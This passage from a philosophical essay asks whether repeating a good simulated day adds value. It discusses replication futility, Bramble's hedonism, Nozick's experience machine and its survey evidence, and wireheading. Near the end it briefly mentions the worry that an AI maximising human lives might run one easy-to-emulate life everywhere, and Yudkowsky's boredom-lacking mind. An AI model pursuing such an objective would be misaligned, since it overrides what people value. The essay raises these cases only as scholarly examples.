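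Kent's examples include only good lives. People who would feel little gratitude for a copied year of happiness might be horrified by a plan to copy a year of agony. If we count their lack of gratitude as evidence that repeating good experiences adds nothing of value, we should also count their horror as evidence that repeating bad ones does harm.

Some of the preference for a billion different people may also come from fairness. As Kent says, giving Alice N lives and everyone else none seems unjust even if each life benefits her as much as the first. Fairness would also count against running one village's day 1,000 times on a machine that could instead host 1,000 different villages for a day each. But it gives no reason to prefer 1,000 different days for Ines and her neighbours to 1,000 runs of the same Thursday, because the same people benefit either way.

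Parfit imagined dividing into two people and thought this would be about as good as ordinary survival, even though it doubled the years to be lived. Kent takes this to suggest that Parfit leaned towards replication futility. But Parfit's two successors would lead different lives, so if the doubled years add little, repetition can't be the reason. Parfit's judgement would count just as much against giving somebody a second life full of new experiences.

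Diminishing returns also has a problem with timing. Kent sees no good reason to care whether the copies run one after another or all at once. If 1,000 computers ran the village Thursday at the same time, no run would come first, so we couldn't give one run 10 units and another almost nothing. Under the geometric rule, we would have to divide just under 100 units equally among them, or about 0.1 each. Ines's day would then be worth a hundredth of what it would have been worth alone, because of events on other computers that don't affect how her day feels.

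### Is a day worth more if it happens only once?

Schwitzgebel considers another possible reason to value repetition less: there may be something precious about a thing that happens only once. If there were two Mona Lisas, each would presumably be less valuable than the one we have, and if there were a billion, none would be worth much. He asks whether this is only market thinking, a habit of valuing things by what we would pay for them when they are scarce.

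Prices can be a misleading guide to how much good each repetition adds. Suppose collectors would spend £500 million in total on Mona Lisas, however many there were. Two would sell for £250 million each, and a thousand for £500,000 each. The total market value would stay the same because collectors will spend only a limited amount. But a visitor looking at one of the thousand could enjoy it as much as if it were the only one. Ines's Thursdays aren't for sale, so a falling price can't make the reruns worth less.

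Uniqueness might still matter apart from price. Gwen Bradford's *Uniqueness, Intrinsic Value, and Reasons* (2023) is about a tension this creates. If being unique makes a good thing better in itself, making another takes away some of the first one's value, yet we usually think we have some reason to bring about more of what is good. An operator who thought uniqueness mattered enough would cancel run 2 to protect the value of run 1, although Ines would lose a good day and gain nothing she could feel.

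Even if uniqueness has value, it justifies only a limited discount. Suppose that 3 of the 10 units of value in Ines's Thursday depend on its happening only once. Two runs are then worth 7 each, or 14 in total, and 1,000 runs are worth 7,000. The first run loses 3 units when the day is repeated, but every run after the second adds 7 to the total. If 6 of the 10 units depend on uniqueness, two runs are worth only 8, less than one run, but three are worth 12. The value of uniqueness implies that the thousandth run adds nothing only if the day's whole value depends on being unique, and in that case a second run would reduce the total to zero.

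Variety gives a better reason for preferring different days. Noah Lemos discusses it in *Summation, Variety, and Indeterminate Value* (2010), which Bramble cites for a suggestion related to his own. Roderick Chisholm drew from Franz Brentano's work the older principle that, among things equally good on their own, two that differ make a better whole than two that are exactly alike. On this principle, we can prefer a billion different people to a billion Alices without saying that any Alice is worth less than the first, because the variety of the different lives adds value. But to make Ines's dull days better than the loop, variety would have to add over 5,000 units, more than all those days are worth separately.

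The forum post *Population ethics and the value of variety* proposes a compromise in which repeatable pleasures, such as eating ice cream, add up each time, but other good things, such as creating something new or seeing a film for the first time, add up only if they vary. If 4 of Ines's 10 units come from repeatable pleasures and 6 from the other kind, 1,000 runs of the loop are worth 4,006 units, which is less than the dull days are worth. With an even split, the runs are worth 5,005 units, which is more.

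The reset makes it hard to decide which pleasures belong in which group, because Ines could see a film for the first time in every run. Creating something new is different, since a song she composes on Thursday morning in run 2 already existed in run 1, even if she feels just as inventive the second time.

### A pig's life and an oyster's

Bramble claims that purely repeated pleasures, those that bring nothing new in how they feel, add nothing to a life. The claim is only about what these pleasures are worth in themselves. He uses it to answer the old objection that hedonism is a philosophy fit for pigs.

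In Fred Feldman's example, a man called Porky lives in a pigsty for many years and gets great pleasure from crude sexual activities there. He has no friends and no interesting knowledge, but he never feels pain, loneliness or boredom. If pleasure is all that matters, a long enough life of this kind seems better than an ordinary human life. Some hedonists accept that conclusion, but Bramble rejects it for two reasons. He argues that bodily pleasures are easy to notice but less pleasurable than they seem, while love, learning and art give us far more pleasure than we can easily observe in ourselves. He also argues that Porky's pleasures soon become more of the same. Chris Heathwood objected that Porky could move from farm to farm and try other animals, but Bramble replies that he would mostly be finding new ways to have the same pleasures.

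Ines spends her Thursday with people she loves and at work she cares about, so it contains the pleasures Bramble rates most highly. If the loop is worth little to her after the first run, the reason must be the repetition rather than the kind of pleasure.

Bramble expects readers to object that some familiar pleasures are clearly worth having again, such as the same coffee every morning or the scent of a gardenia he has smelled a hundred times. He answers that such pleasures often contain something subtly new, perhaps because the company or the conversation has changed. Even those that don't can relax us or keep us going until we reach new ones. In the loop, though, nothing about Ines's breakfast is new in run 2, and it can only sustain her through a day she has already had. On Bramble's view, the later runs add nothing to her life in themselves and don't help her reach anything that would.

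Choi, in *Avoiding the Swine*, repeats the philosopher Willem van der Deijl's question of why only some pleasure and pain should matter if pleasure and pain are the only things that matter in themselves. Bramble answers that hedonists can judge a pleasure's worth by whether it is new as well as by how pleasurable it is, as long as they count only what makes a difference to a person's experience. That makes his view consistent, but it doesn't explain why newness should matter so much. Choi points out that drinking water when we are thirsty still gives us some pleasure, however often we have done it before.

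The village also shows how much Bramble's view depends on a person's history. A captive who swam every summer of her former life gets little or nothing from Thursday's swim, even in run 1. A native with false memories of those summers has a swim that feels exactly the same, but she gets its full worth because she has never really swum before.

The view also has the awkward result that an operator who wanted to create as much well-being as possible would have a reason to hope that each reset ended Ines's life and a new woman woke up the next morning. None of these women would have had a Thursday before, so each would get the full 10 units, and 1,000 runs would produce 10,000 units. If Ines survived the resets, the total would be 10.

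Crisp (2003), in *Hedonism Reconsidered*, deals with a similar objection without discounting repetition. In his example, a soul waiting to be born can choose between the life of the composer Joseph Haydn, who will live to 77, and that of an oyster that feels only mild pleasure, like someone floating very drunk in a warm bath. An angel offers to make the oyster's life as long as the soul likes. If a day of the oyster's pleasure is worth a thousandth of one of Haydn's and we add up the days, the oyster's life will be worth more than Haydn's after 77,000 years.

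Crisp replies that some enjoyments may be so much better than others that no quantity of the lesser kind could make up for losing them. Someone who has enjoyed both iced lemonade and *Pride and Prejudice* might say that no amount of lemonade could replace the novel's wit and characterization. This helps a hedonist rank the village above version D, in which a single moment of pleasure repeats. But it doesn't lower the value of the village's own reruns, since each one contains the better enjoyments. Crisp also considers an oyster with very strong desires for its own experiences. He thinks the strength of those desires determines how much the oyster enjoys the experiences, so he accepts that its life could be better than Haydn's.

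In *The Role of Pleasure in Well-Being*, Bramble uses the oyster to support his own view. He says that extra years of the same warm bath seem to add nothing to its life, and that watching the same silly sitcom again and again seems a waste of time even if you laugh as much as ever. The sitcom is weak evidence about the village. Someone who spends an evening on it could have been doing something better, so the evening may seem wasted because of what she missed. To test whether the laughter itself has lost its value, we would have to suppose that her only alternative was a dreamless sleep, and then many people would choose the sitcom.

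### Repeated pain

Travis Timmerman and Felipe Pereira argue in *Non-Repeatable Hedonism Is False* that Bramble cannot give an acceptable account of repeated pain. He can say either that repeated pains keep making a life worse although repeated pleasures don't make it better, or that neither affects how good the life is.

They think treating pleasure and pain so differently is deeply implausible and also leads to implausible advice about how to maximise well-being. Ines's day illustrates both problems. It contains 12 units of pleasure and 2 of pain. If repeated pleasures add nothing but repeated pains count in full, run 1 is worth 10 units and each later run is worth minus 2. The total after N runs is 12 − 2N, which falls to zero at run 6 and to minus 1,988 at run 1,000. It would then be best for Ines if the operators switched the machine off after one day, even though she enjoys the later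 days as much as the first and the quarrel hurts no more than it did the first time.

Treating repeated pains and repeated pleasures alike avoids that result but, according to Timmerman and Pereira, it allows a life of eternal suffering to be no worse than one of eternal pleasure. Suppose Ines lives through the good Thursday once and the Thursday with the abscessed tooth once, and their values add up to zero. The operators then choose one of these days and repeat it forever. If repeated pains and repeated pleasures both count for nothing, her life is equally good whichever day they choose.

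Bramble, in *Passé Pains*, defends treating pleasures and pains alike. He starts with people who still feel certain pains but aren't bothered by them. He thinks these pains are no longer bad for them because they are just more of the same, and that the people aren't bothered because they recognise this at some level.

That may describe somebody who has lived with an aching knee for years, but it fits Tomas poorly, because he can't get used to his kidney stone. Bramble could say that the reset prevents Tomas from recognising that his pain no longer matters. But then Bramble would be treating the calm of people who are used to their pain as evidence that it has stopped being bad, while dismissing Tomas's distress as a mistake. A simpler explanation of both cases is that a familiar pain does less harm only if people get used to it.

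Bramble could also weaken his claim and allow that purely repeated pleasures add a little intrinsic value. In his chapter on the role of pleasure, he says at one point that they contribute "little or no" such value. But if each repetition added even a small fixed amount, Porky and the oyster would eventually overtake everyone else in well-being. Timmerman and Pereira argue that giving up the ban on repetition would remove the distinctive part of Bramble's theory and weaken his defence against this kind of objection.

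With a geometric decline, each repetition would add some value, but the oyster's total would stay below a fixed limit. If the same rule applied to pain, an eternity of Ines's toothache would never be as bad as ten different days that were each as miserable. Anyone who finds that unbelievable has a reason to count repeated pains in full, but then has to count repeated pleasures in full too or explain why pleasure and pain are different.

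### One changed detail

Suppose that a day is worth 10 units, that exact repeats add nothing, and that new days count in full. If every run is identical, 1,000 runs are worth 10 units. Now suppose the operators make a gull cry over the harbour at a slightly different pitch in each run. Ines hears it, but it doesn't affect anything she thinks or does. No run is now an exact repeat, so the 1,000 runs are worth 10,000 units. It's hard to believe that the pitch of a gull's cry could make a difference of 9,990 units to how well Ines's life goes.

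Kent uses this to argue that near-repeats must be worth about as little as exact ones. He imagines emulations with small faults, such as a spot in someone's vision that is briefly the wrong shade. Such a fault hardly affects how good one life is, so it should hardly affect how good N lives are together. If N perfect copies are worth no more than one life, N copies with different tiny faults are worth at most slightly more than one life.

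The argument works only if value changes smoothly, so that small differences in what happens make only small differences to how good it is. A believer in unification can reject this, because unification applies only to exact copies, but then faces a result that is hard to accept: the pitch of a gull's cry would matter far more than whether Tomas's day with a kidney stone was repeated another 999 times. Running the day 1,000 times would cause 10 units of suffering if the cry were always the same, and 10,000 if its pitch differed each time.

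We could instead count only the new pleasures in each rerun. If a new cry is worth 0.01 units to Ines, the 999 reruns with different gulls add 9.99 units, for a total of 19.99. This removes the sudden jump, but it also removes most of the value of ordinary life. When Mary drinks her usual coffee in a new café, we would count whatever the café adds but not the coffee. If we say that the new café makes the whole pleasure count again, then a new gull can do the same for Ines's whole day, and the sudden jump returns.

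A more general approach is to measure how different two days are and discount each day by its similarity to earlier ones. According to Kent, such a measure would have to assign a distance to any two lives, with zero for identical ones, and we would also need a rule for calculating the value of a group of lives from those distances. Choi objects that Bramble never says how varied pleasures must be to count as diverse. The same problem arises here, because somebody has to decide how much difference is enough.

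Even a simple rule can give strange results. Suppose we score the distance between two days from 0 to 100 and credit each day with 10 units multiplied by its distance from the most similar earlier day, divided by 100. Suppose also that Ines lives 1,000 quiet days outside the loop, each 0.1 further from the first. By the end her daughter is nearly three years older and almost everything has changed, so the last day is 99.9 away from the first. But each new day is only 0.1 away from the day before, so it adds 0.01 units. With 10 units for the first day, the whole period is worth 19.99. The first and last days alone would be worth the same, so the 998 days between them add nothing.

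Kent worries more about comparing people, because a measure of similarity could imply that a group of people with similar jobs and habits was worth less than a more varied group of the same size. He thinks any sensible measure might have to treat any two people now alive as infinitely different, and he warns that arguments for other measures could become thinly disguised attempts to dehumanise groups that somebody dislikes. He is less sure that this rule applies to worker ants, cows or sheep, whose lives may be more alike. Even for people, the rule might eventually fail, because if the range of possible lives is limited in a suitable mathematical sense, a large enough population must contain two lives that are as similar as we like.

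The remaining option is to count every repeat in full, whether or not it is exact. The gull's cry then matters only for the pleasure it gives. Repeated pain stays as bad as it feels, and nobody has to measure how alike two lives are. But we must then prefer 1,000 Thursdays at 10 units to 1,000 different days at 5, unless variety is worth more than 5,000 units in itself. We must also accept that a long enough oyster life could be better than Haydn's, unless Crisp is right that no amount of one pleasure can replace another. On a larger scale, Kent fears that an artificial intelligence might try to maximise the number of human lives by finding the one easiest to emulate and running it everywhere.

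These implications are easier to accept when the question is only about Ines's well-being. Someone who is appalled by a universe full of Alices may be thinking of all the different people who could have lived instead, who aren't included in a count of the good in Alice's lives. Similarly, we can count every Thursday in full without having to choose the loop when the operators could run an equally good Friday.

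## How the loop differs from the experience machine

A judge who counts all of Ines's Thursdays in full may still doubt that pleasant days are enough. Robert Nozick raised that doubt in 1974 with the experience machine. His objection may seem to cover the village too, because in both cases a machine supplies good experiences to people who don't know their real situation. Before applying it to the loop, we need to know what Nozick argued and how well his argument has held up. Philosophers have spent years testing it on students, online volunteers and other philosophers.

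### Nozick's argument

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick imagined that neuropsychologists could stimulate your brain so that you seemed to be writing a great novel or making a friend while you floated in a tank. He then asked whether you should plug in for life, with all your experiences programmed in advance (quoted in Rowland 2017, *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*). His 1989 version, reproduced in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, removes some possible reasons for refusing. Trustworthy beings from another galaxy provide machines for everyone, so nobody needs you to stay out, and once inside you don't remember having entered.

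The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If nothing mattered to us except how our lives feel from the inside, we would have no reason to refuse the machine.
2. We do have reasons to refuse it.
3. So something matters to us besides how our lives feel from the inside.

To refute hedonism, Nozick's followers must also argue from what matters to people to what is good for them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that the second doesn't follow deductively from the first, since most people value wealth and that doesn't mean everyone should. The better version is an inference to the best explanation, on which so many people care about reality because living in contact with it is good for them. That inference fails if something else better explains why people refuse to enter the machine.

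The online summary *Experience machine* lists Nozick's three reasons for refusing the machine. We want to do certain things, not just experience doing them. We also want to be a certain sort of person, and to have contact with a reality deeper than anything people have made. He then imagined other machines to meet these wants. A transformation machine would turn us into whatever sort of person we wanted to be, and a result machine would bring about in the world whatever results we would have achieved. He found these machines disturbing too, because they would be living our lives for us.

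### Who refuses, and why

In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) gave the original story to 79 students, and 66 of them (84%) preferred reality. In *Nozick's experience machine*, Hindriks and Douven (2018) used a shorter version, and 71% of their participants refused the machine. Philosophers answer similarly. In *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers asked 1,785 philosophers whether they would enter an experience machine. Of the 1,642 who answered, 77% said no or leaned that way and 13% said yes, according to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*.

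The survey doesn't show why the philosophers refused. In their *Editors' thoughts*, Bourget and Chalmers wonder whether they should have asked if it is rational to enter, and say they left readers to fill in the machine's details. A philosopher who would stay out for her children's sake therefore gave the same answer as one who thinks life in a tank is worthless. Guido Löhr found in 2018 that some philosophers refused because they couldn't ignore a husband and son, although the question concerned only their own good. The philosophers in his study were only slightly more consistent than other people across versions of the story.

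Many students also had reasons that the story rules out, such as a fear that the machine would break down. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that 34% of those who refused in Weijers's survey had disregarded part of the story in this way. When Hindriks and Douven replaced the machine with a pill, the share who accepted rose from 29% to 53%. The increase could come from a dislike of tanks and electrodes, but it could also come from a concern for contact with reality, because the pill changes how people feel without changing what they perceive.

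### Asking people who are already inside

The most important rival explanation is status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. According to Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, it arises because people value a gain only about half as much as avoiding an equal loss. In one experiment he describes, researchers randomly gave students either a mug or a chocolate bar, and only about 10% swapped when given the chance. In another, two groups of electricity customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. About 60% preferred the one the researchers had labelled as their current service, and only 6% preferred the other group's service.

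Nozick asks whether you would give up the life you have, so this bias alone could make you refuse. De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, therefore reversed the question. He asked undergraduates with no background in philosophy to imagine that a stranger comes to the door and explains that, because of a mix-up, they have spent their whole life so far in an experience machine. They can return to their real life or stay connected. The student essay *a response to experience machine* (2022) quotes wording in which the company promises to "remove the memories of this conversation" for anyone who stays. The versions differed in what the stranger revealed about life outside the machine. The figures for the first three versions come from The Chronicle of Higher Education, and those for the last come from the notes to Weijers's student survey.

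| Life outside the machine | Chose to leave | Chose to stay |
|---|---|---|
| No information | 54% | 46% |
| A prisoner in a maximum-security prison | 13% | 87% |
| A multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% | 50% |
| Not at all like your life so far | 41% | 59% |

If people refused Nozick's machine because they valued reality, we would expect most of them to leave De Brigard's. De Brigard concluded that the usual reaction to Nozick's story isn't evidence that people value being in touch with reality. In a 2025 chapter, *Reality Doesn't Matter*, he adds risk aversion as a further explanation for that reaction.

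De Brigard had only about 24 students for each version, so the difference between 54% and 50% is one student. Summaries can exaggerate the reversal. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that the share choosing reality fell to 13%, but that figure comes from the version in which leaving meant waking up in prison. In the version that gave no information about life outside, slightly more than half were willing to leave, even though the simulation was the only life they had known.

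When the messenger tells Ines about the loop, she is in much the same position as the people De Brigard's stranger approaches. She already lives in the simulation, has formed her attachments there, and will forget the conversation. If the messenger offered her a life outside the simulation, status quo bias would probably incline her to stay.

It's less clear what the bias would do if he offered her Friday. The operators see the loop as the status quo and Friday as a change, but Ines remembers years of one day following another, so to her Friday is normal and the loop is an alarming change. The bias could therefore make her too keen on Friday, just as it could make De Brigard's students too keen on the machine. It could also affect outside observers, who have always had a next day and may overrate having one. We could check by asking people to imagine learning that today has already repeated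 many times, and to choose between letting it repeat and going on to tomorrow, which none of these experiments did.

### Bias, or love?

Preferring what you already have can be rational. Basil Smith argued in 2011 that De Brigard's students may simply have wanted to keep people and places they valued. The same kind of attachment complicates the story Weijers calls the Trip to Reality. A philosopher at a conference swallows a pill, wakes up in a slightly duller real world, and discovers that nearly all her friends and family are in machines of their own or never existed. If she wants to go back, it may be because she misses her family.

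Weijers later tested how much relationships matter in *There's No Place Like Home* (2019). Of 140 online participants, 42% thought it would be best for them to accept a permanent place in a machine. He told another 101 people that all their friends and family had already entered separate machines and would be out of contact whatever they decided. In that group, 68% thought it best to accept. Much of people's apparent attachment to reality therefore seems to be attachment to particular people.

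This matters for the village because Ines could escape the loop without leaving anybody behind. Her daughter and her brother would be there on Friday. If a villager turned down a life outside to stay with her family, that would give us no reason to think she would turn down Friday too.

### What the answers show about value

Weijers also wrote a story meant to reduce the bias in both directions. A stranger, Boris, learns that he has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and that nearly all his most enjoyable experiences came from the machine. He must choose one or the other for good, and he won't remember choosing. Of 82 students, about 55% said the machine would be best for Boris, compared with 16% who would plug into Nozick's machine. Weijers later broke down this roughly 40-point difference. He attributed 16 points to removing distractions from the story, 12 to choosing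 for a stranger, and 12 to making the status quo neutral, so status quo bias explains less than a third of the difference. He concluded that the Boris story neither refutes nor strongly supports theories on which only experience matters.

Rowland objected that Boris gets far more pleasure in the machine, so people who choose it for him may still value reality. That would also fit De Brigard's results, since the share of people who chose to stay in the machine fell from 87% to 50% when the life outside was in Monaco instead of prison. When Rowland changed the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way, 73 of 81 people chose reality for him.

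This result has its own weakness, after which Weijers and Nicholls named *Freebie Problem* (2018). Even somebody who is 99% sure that only pleasure matters should choose reality if she loses no pleasure by doing so, in case she is wrong. Participants also had no option for saying that the two lives were equally good, although only one of the 73 who chose reality wrote that it made no difference.

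So we can't conclude that hedonism is false because people refuse the machine, or that reality is worthless because they would stay in one. Many people seem to care about reality but be willing to give some of it up for enough pleasure. A judge can't dismiss Ines's happy Thursdays by pointing out that 84% of students would refuse to enter the machine. We have to ask whether Nozick's reasons for refusing apply to her.

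### Doing things

A novelist in Nozick's experience machine writes nothing, because the program has fixed her experiences in advance. The village is an active simulation, so Ines's apology to her brother comes from her own deliberation. Her brother is conscious, so he hears the apology and feels better for it. In this respect the village is much more like ordinary life than like the machine.

Repetition doesn't change that, as long as the computer computes the whole day again in every run. If the operators instead recorded the villagers' experiences in run 1 and played them back into their minds from then on, Ines would experience deciding to apologise in run 2 without deciding anything. Nozick's first reason would then apply in full.

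Ines's actions in a genuine rerun can be worthwhile even though the reset wipes out their effects. A nurse who spends an afternoon easing the pain of a man who dies that night has really helped him, though nothing she did for him lasts until morning. Ines's apology is like this, but her work on the boat is different because she does it for the sake of Saturday. Nozick's result machine would give us lasting results without our having to act. The loop is almost the opposite, because Ines acts all day and has no lasting results.

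### Being a certain sort of person

Nozick called someone floating in the tank "an indeterminate blob", and thought there was no answer to whether such a person was brave or kind. Ines does have a definite character. She is quick to quarrel and quick to make up, and the people around her feel the effects of both.

The machine may also have to distort its users' characters. The philosopher Christopher Belshaw argued in 2014 that somebody who knows she is nothing special would find it odd to be suddenly rushing up mountains and rivalling Proust. To make her triumphs believable, the machine would have to alter her a good deal. The village day contains nothing that a woman like Ines would find hard to believe, so the builders don't need to alter her in this way.

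However, wanting to be a certain sort of person usually includes wanting to become one. The loop gives Ines a real character but prevents her from changing it. At supper she resolves to keep her temper in future, and by morning the resolution has gone. A tank user whose program included years of struggling with her temper might at least believe that she had improved.

### Being alone and being wrong

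Nozick's third reason, contact with reality, combines several things. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates being alone from being wrong. You are alone in a simulated world if nobody else in it is conscious, including the partner who seems to look back at you. You can be wrong about the simulated world or about the world outside it. Carlsmith imagines a physicist whose machine feeds her data that are false even about the simulated world, including reports of eclipses that never happened there. She is delighted with her theory, but it is true of neither the simulated world nor the one outside it.

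Ines's neighbours are conscious, so the friendship and kindness in the village are as real as the villagers' minds. In an individual simulation, her day would feel the same to her, but the people she loved would not exist.

Ines also differs from the physicist because she is right when she believes that there is a hole in the boat, that the tide is out and that her daughter has eaten. In *Reality+* (2022), David Chalmers defends beliefs like these by arguing that the things in a simulation are real digital objects, made of processes in a computer. On his view, the boat exists, affects other things in the village, and is there whether or not anyone is thinking about it. Chalmers thinks that for someone who has always lived in a simulation, the word "boat" refers to digital objects like this one, so what she says about them can be true.

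Ines's digital boat can carry her across her own harbour, which is all she has ever wanted from it. A critic may still object that it isn't really a boat because it couldn't carry anyone across a physical harbour. But even this critic should accept that the friendships in the simulation are real, because friendship requires other minds but no particular material.

Part of Nozick's third reason does apply to the village. The builders made everything in it, so a villager who wanted to find the ultimate laws of nature would be studying the rules of a program. A devout villager who hoped to know the creator of the world might be dismayed to learn that a team of engineers made it. But both villagers would have the same complaint if the simulation never repeated, so it's an objection to living in a simulation, not to the loop.

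Chalmers's argument doesn't apply to Ines's belief that tomorrow is Friday. Her beliefs about her boat can be true because they are about a digital boat, but there is no digital Friday, so she is wrong about the simulated world as well as the one outside.

### How serious is one false belief about tomorrow?

The builders can keep the deception small. Suppose the village had existed for decades before the first looped Thursday, so Ines really had the childhood she remembers. She would then be seriously mistaken about only one thing in her life, which is what happens after midnight. The natives of version B are worse off because they are also mistaken about their pasts.

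Ines's mistake differs from the tank user's in what each would lose on learning the truth. The tank user would discover that she had never written the novel and that her friends had never existed. Most of what she valued in her past would be gone. Ines would still have mended the boat, raised her daughter to her present age and made peace with her brother, but she would lose her future, including Saturday's launch.

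A woman in the ordinary world who goes to bed on Thursday expecting Friday, and dies in her sleep, has the same false belief as Ines. We would be sorry that she had no Friday, but nobody would say that she had spent her last day in an experience machine. Her false belief seems to add little to the loss of the day itself.

Not knowing that the day repeats matters somewhat more for Ines, because it affects her other decisions. She saves a good bottle of wine for Sunday and spends her morning working on a boat she will never launch. Had she known, she might have drunk the wine and taken her daughter swimming. If a Thursday planned that way would have been worth 12 units instead of 10, she loses 2 units a day, or 2,000 over 1,000 runs. That loss is real, though the distress of knowing could easily be greater.

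In version A, a volunteer still holds a false belief, even though she imposed it on herself by consenting. At breakfast she expects Friday as confidently as any native does. In this respect version A is the closest to Nozick's 1989 story, in which the user also chooses the machine and then forgets. Version B is closer to De Brigard's story, because the natives never chose to be where they are.

To correct the volunteers' mistake, the builders would have to let them wake up each morning knowing that the day repeats. The volunteers would also have to keep their true memories of the outside world, or they would be mistaken about something else. They would then have no important illusions, but they would still never reach the next day.

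### Changing one thing at a time

We can separate the two objections by imagining two variants of the village. The first is a physical village in the ordinary world, which a law of nature returns every midnight to its state that morning, atom for atom. Nozick's objection to a man-made reality would not apply, because nobody built this village, but Ines still never gets to Saturday. The second village is simulated but never resets. It remains artificial, but Ines launches the boat, learns to keep her temper and watches her daughter grow up. Anyone who would rather live in the second village than the first is more troubled by the loop than by the simulation.

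A judge who treats the village as an experience machine may therefore condemn it for the wrong reasons. He will wrongly say that Ines's friendships are fake, and he may recommend taking her out of the simulation. That could separate her from everyone she loves, when she only needed the day to stop repeating.

He would make the opposite mistake if he read De Brigard and concluded that dislike of the village must be mostly bias because dislike of the machine is. The people who chose to stay in De Brigard's machine chose a life that, as far as they could tell, would go on. Their simulated children would seem to grow up, and their simulated projects would seem to succeed or fail. Nozick's machine could give Ines the experience of launching her boat, which she will never have in the village.

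## The wireheading objection

The experience machine keeps its user happy by giving her false beliefs about the world, and the loop keeps Ines hopeful by letting her believe that Friday will come. Wireheading doesn't need false beliefs. A wirehead can know that a wire is producing his satisfaction and that nothing else in his life is going well, and still want the stimulation to continue. Since wireheads don't mind their condition either, wireheading is a good test of the argument that the village is acceptable because nobody in it minds.

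### From rats to wireheads

In 1954 the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner reported that rats repeatedly pressed a lever to send a weak electric current into their own brains. In later experiments, some rats starved because they spent their short daily feeding time pressing for current instead of food.

The science fiction writer Larry Niven gave wireheads their name in his novella *Death by Ecstasy* (1969). Owen Jennison is found dead in a locked apartment in Los Angeles with a transformer plugged into his head. He seems to have starved while stimulating the pleasure centre of his brain. The detective, an old friend, refuses to believe that Owen would have become a wirehead, and suspects murder. He relies on what he knew of Owen before the wire, because anyone would have seemed content with a current running through his pleasure centre.

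A rat that keeps pressing a lever may want each pulse of current without enjoying it. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues distinguished wanting something from liking it. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, so their faces give some measure of liking. In 1991 Berridge and Elliot Valenstein gave rats a current that made them eat greedily, but the rats' faces showed no more pleasure in the food than before.

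We therefore need to distinguish a craving wirehead, who wants more current but gets little or no pleasure from it, from a blissful one, who enjoys every moment. Version D, the single moment of intense pleasure that resets and returns, is blissful by stipulation.

### The objection in steps

1. If the loop is acceptable because nobody inside it objects, then any condition is acceptable once the people in it can't object.
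2. Wireheads can't object to wireheading.
3. So if the loop is acceptable because nobody inside it objects, wireheading is acceptable too.
4. Wireheading isn't acceptable.
5. So the lack of objection isn't enough to make the loop acceptable.

The argument is valid, so a defender of the village has to reject a premise or find a better defence. But the argument doesn't show that the loop is bad. The village could still be acceptable because its days are good, or because the alternative is worse.

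A defender might object that step 1 is unfair, since nobody thinks every kind of silence counts as acceptance. A patient under general anaesthetic can't object to an operation, but that doesn't entitle surgeons to do whatever they like to him. Wireheads are a harder case because they aren't silent. A wirehead who is asked whether he wants to stop will say no, probably with more conviction than Ines would show if asked at noon whether she was having a nice day.

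Step 2 means that the wire has removed a wirehead's reasons to complain, along with everything else he cared about, not that he is unable to speak. *What's wrong with being wirehead* (2013), a web essay, warns that people who try wireheading before judging it will almost certainly have made their choice already. They will lose their friends' trust and use up whatever keeps them alive, and they won't care enough to stop.

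Step 4 is less obvious than it first appears, because much of what horrifies us in that description is a side effect. The essay's wirehead neglects people who depend on him and faces terrible pain if the current stops. In version D, nobody depends on the person, the pleasure never runs out, and there is no withdrawal. Someone who still finds D unacceptable must think that a life can contain as much pleasure as anyone could want and still lack something important. Someone who doesn't can instead use a wirehead in step 4 who craves the next pulse and never objects, but enjoys nothing. Hardly anyone would call his condition acceptable, so the conclusion then follows even for a hedonist.

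### Hidden facts and altered judges

The most promising reply is that Ines and the wirehead fail to object for different reasons. The operators have hidden a fact from Ines but left her judgement as it was, so we could tell her the fact and ask again. The wirehead may already have all the facts, but telling him more wouldn't help, because the wire has changed how he weighs them.

This difference affects how we can find out what each person really thinks. Somebody in the village could test the defence "she wouldn't mind if she knew" by telling Ines about the loop and listening to her answer. To get the man's unaltered opinion of wireheading, we would have to ask him before the wire went in, or after it came out and its effects had worn off. While the wire is in, it's true that he doesn't mind, but this is no defence of wireheading because the wire guarantees it.

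It's less clear that the difference makes the loop morally better. Once the wire is in, the person may no longer be someone who would object to it, so most of the wrong lies in implanting it. In the village, a resident who might well object wakes up every morning, and the operators prevent her from objecting by not telling her about the loop. That looks more like deceiving a competent adult than changing one. Many people would consider deception less serious, but it means the operators can't claim to be acting on her judgement, because they have deliberately avoided asking for it.

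The reset can remove objections as well as hide facts. Suppose that in run 500 a messenger tells Ines about the loop, and by evening she has thought it over and firmly decided that she wants it to stop. When the operators restore the morning state at midnight, they remove her objection, which is much closer to what the wire does. The resemblance isn't complete, because the reset restores Ines to a state that was once her own and leaves her able to reach the same conclusion again. But if the operators know about her objection and erase it, they are doing more than withholding information.

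The distinction becomes harder to rely on if the builders also remove boredom. They could separately change whether the villagers remember earlier runs and whether repetition can bore them. If the villagers remember earlier runs, the loop isn't exact, whether or not repetition can bore them.

| | Boredom intact | Boredom removed |
|---|---|---|
| No memory of earlier runs | Ines as she is: unaware of the loop, and able to judge it if told | Unaware of the loop, and unlikely to complain of monotony even if told |
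| Memory of every run | Informed and probably sick of Thursday | Informed and content, but builders have altered the judge |

Gorman mentions forgetting old projects as one way for an immortal to escape boredom. Someone who favours it might prefer the village's method to the edit, because forgetting removes what has grown stale but leaves the person as easily bored as before. She would still notice if something in her life became tedious within a single day.

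Even without boredom, Ines could object to the loop on other grounds, such as wanting to see her daughter grow up. To make sure that she accepted the loop after hearing about it, the builders would have to remove that wish too, then her interest in the boat, and then any dislike of being deceived. Each change makes her acceptance more certain but weaker as evidence that the loop is good for her. At some point she becomes a wirehead in the sense that matters to the argument, although she still swims and eats supper and nobody has touched her pleasure centre. No single change obviously makes her one. If the builders removed only her boredom, she could still judge most things about the loop, so her acceptance would be some evidence that it was good for her in every respect except its monotony.

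### A mind that never gets bored

Eliezer Yudkowsky writes about how to give artificial intelligence goals that people could live with. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), he argues that human values have several parts, and that a future shaped by a mind lacking just one of them could be worth nothing. His first example is a mind that has nearly every human value but lacks boredom, the dislike of doing the same thing repeatedly. He expects it to spend the rest of time replaying one highly optimised experience.

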